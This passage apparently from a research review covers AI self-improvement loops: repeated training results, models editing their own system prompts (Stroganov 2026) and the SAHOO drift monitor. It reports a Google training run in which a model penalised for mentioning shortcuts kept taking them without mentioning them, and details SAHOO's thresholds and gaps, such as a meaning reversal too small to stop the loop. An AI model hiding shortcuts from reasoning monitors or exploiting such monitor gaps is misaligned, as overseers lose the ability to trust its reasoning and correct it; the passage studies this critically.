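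In one of Lin's own checks, training resumed from the best version of the 200-step run ended at a pass rate of 81%, while training resumed from a collapsed version ended at 0%. But the average pass rates over the two 20-step campaigns were 27% and 24%.

A later re-test on a different set of held-out problems reversed another comparison. In the main evaluation, after five campaigns, the larger model scored 12.3% with plain training and 20.0% with memory. In the re-test, it scored 41.5% with plain training and 26.8% with memory, while an untrained model with 32 billion parameters scored 34.2%. There were three runs of each kind, too few to make either ranking reliable. The final scores show that repeated training can fail to produce lasting gains, but not which remedy is best.

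### A penalty that hid the fault

A safeguard can also improve a measurement without improving the behaviour being measured. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

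A model penalised for reasoning that mentions a shortcut can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of the reasoning. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement, but part of it came from the model still using the shortcut without mentioning it. Google cites the incident as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

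### Models that rewrite their own prompts

A model can also change its behaviour without training, by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions it reads before each conversation. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models an empty prompt and tools to draft a new one, test it in conversation, and adopt it, reject it or declare the work finished. Each model had three runs with no assigned goal, three with instructions to make itself happier and three to make itself better, for a total of 54 runs. The usual limit was 20 rounds.

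Whether a model stopped depended more on the model than on the instructions. Both Claude models stopped in every run, usually within three or four rounds. GPT-4o stopped only once, and it was still making changes when Stroganov let one of its runs continue to 101 rounds. The instructions also had an effect. Across all models, they stopped on their own in 83% of runs with no goal, compared with 39% of runs with instructions to improve.

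To test whether the improvements were real, Stroganov generated new answers to test questions from the improvement runs, using both the old and new prompts. The same model then judged the answers without knowing which prompt had produced each one. It saw each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it held both times.

| Model | Runs that stopped | Drafts rejected | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No consistent preference |
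|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 72% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18% | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 16% | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 44% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 4% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Most of the Claude models' wins came from their first prompt, which was compared with no prompt. Their later changes produced two better results, two worse and two with no consistent preference, so the models probably lost little by stopping. Across the five models tested, the first prompt beat no prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons.

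Among the models that kept going, GPT-4o replaced about 30% of its vocabulary each round, with no detectable effect on its answers. GPT-5.1's improvement prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400, but the judge often preferred the shorter answers that the older prompts produced. Gemini, when told to become happier, cycled through personas such as the Weaver, the Gardener and the Prism, criticising each before moving to the next. Several personas returned every four or five rounds, making this one of the clearest oscillations in these experiments.

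Rejecting most drafts works as a damping mechanism, but Gemini rarely stopped even though it rejected 44% of drafts. The models also wrote 631 notes explaining or evaluating changes in the improvement runs, and none mentioned that a difference between two prompts might be noise.

The study measures prompts more than behaviour. Only the 76 comparisons tested the prompts' effects, and they show which answers each model preferred, not which were objectively better. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in the prompts in most runs of every model, but a prompt can mention honesty without making a model more honest. In 22 of the 54 runs, a later prompt dropped all its vocabulary for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty after an earlier one had included it. There were only three runs per condition, the models date from 2024 and 2025, and Stroganov wrote the paper with help from Claude,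 one of the models it studied.

### Watching for drift with SAHOO

The models in Stroganov's experiment controlled when they stopped. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate monitor instead. The system prompts Qwen3-8B to revise its answer to a task for up to 20 rounds and compares each revision with the first answer. This fixed reference point lets it detect slow drift.

The comparison produces a Goal Drift Index, in which every component is scaled to run from 0 to 1:

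The formula is a weighted sum of four changes, with weights of 0.38 for the change in meaning, 0.29 for the change in the distribution of recent answers, 0.21 for the change in format and 0.12 for the change in vocabulary.

The weights and the limit of 0.44 come from a small set of trial tasks in which people had labelled the answers that drifted. SAHOO also checks explicit constraints, such as that code must be valid Python or that an answer must not contain invented facts. To estimate the risk of losing earlier gains, it fits a trend to past scores and calculates the chance that the next score will fall well below the best so far.

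The loop should stop if the index or this risk exceeds its limit, if an answer satisfies none of the constraints, if quality changes by less than 0.01 for three rounds in a row, or if it reaches the maximum number of rounds. Sahoo and colleagues tried this on 63 tasks of each kind:

| Task | Starting quality | Final quality | Average drift | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
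| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthful answers | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Truthfulness improved least, and 91 of the violations were fabrications. The constraint rule stops the loop only when an answer fails every constraint, so it let the loop continue after violations like these.

The drift index has a similar gap. A complete reversal of meaning adds at most 0.38, which is below the limit of 0.44, so a reversal alone could not stop the loop. The index also does not distinguish corrections from harmful changes, so fixing a wrong first answer counts as drift.

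The SAHOO paper gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. It also reports 3,780 rounds, which is exactly 20 for each of the 189 tasks, although the stopping rules should have ended many of them sooner. SAHOO revises answers without retraining the model, so the results may not carry over to training.

The largest gap is that Sahoo and colleagues did not run the loop without its safeguards for comparison. They expect that an unmonitored loop would drift more, but revision alone might have produced the gains, and the low drift might be normal for 20 rounds of revision. Running the same tasks with the monitor switched off would show how much the monitor contributed.
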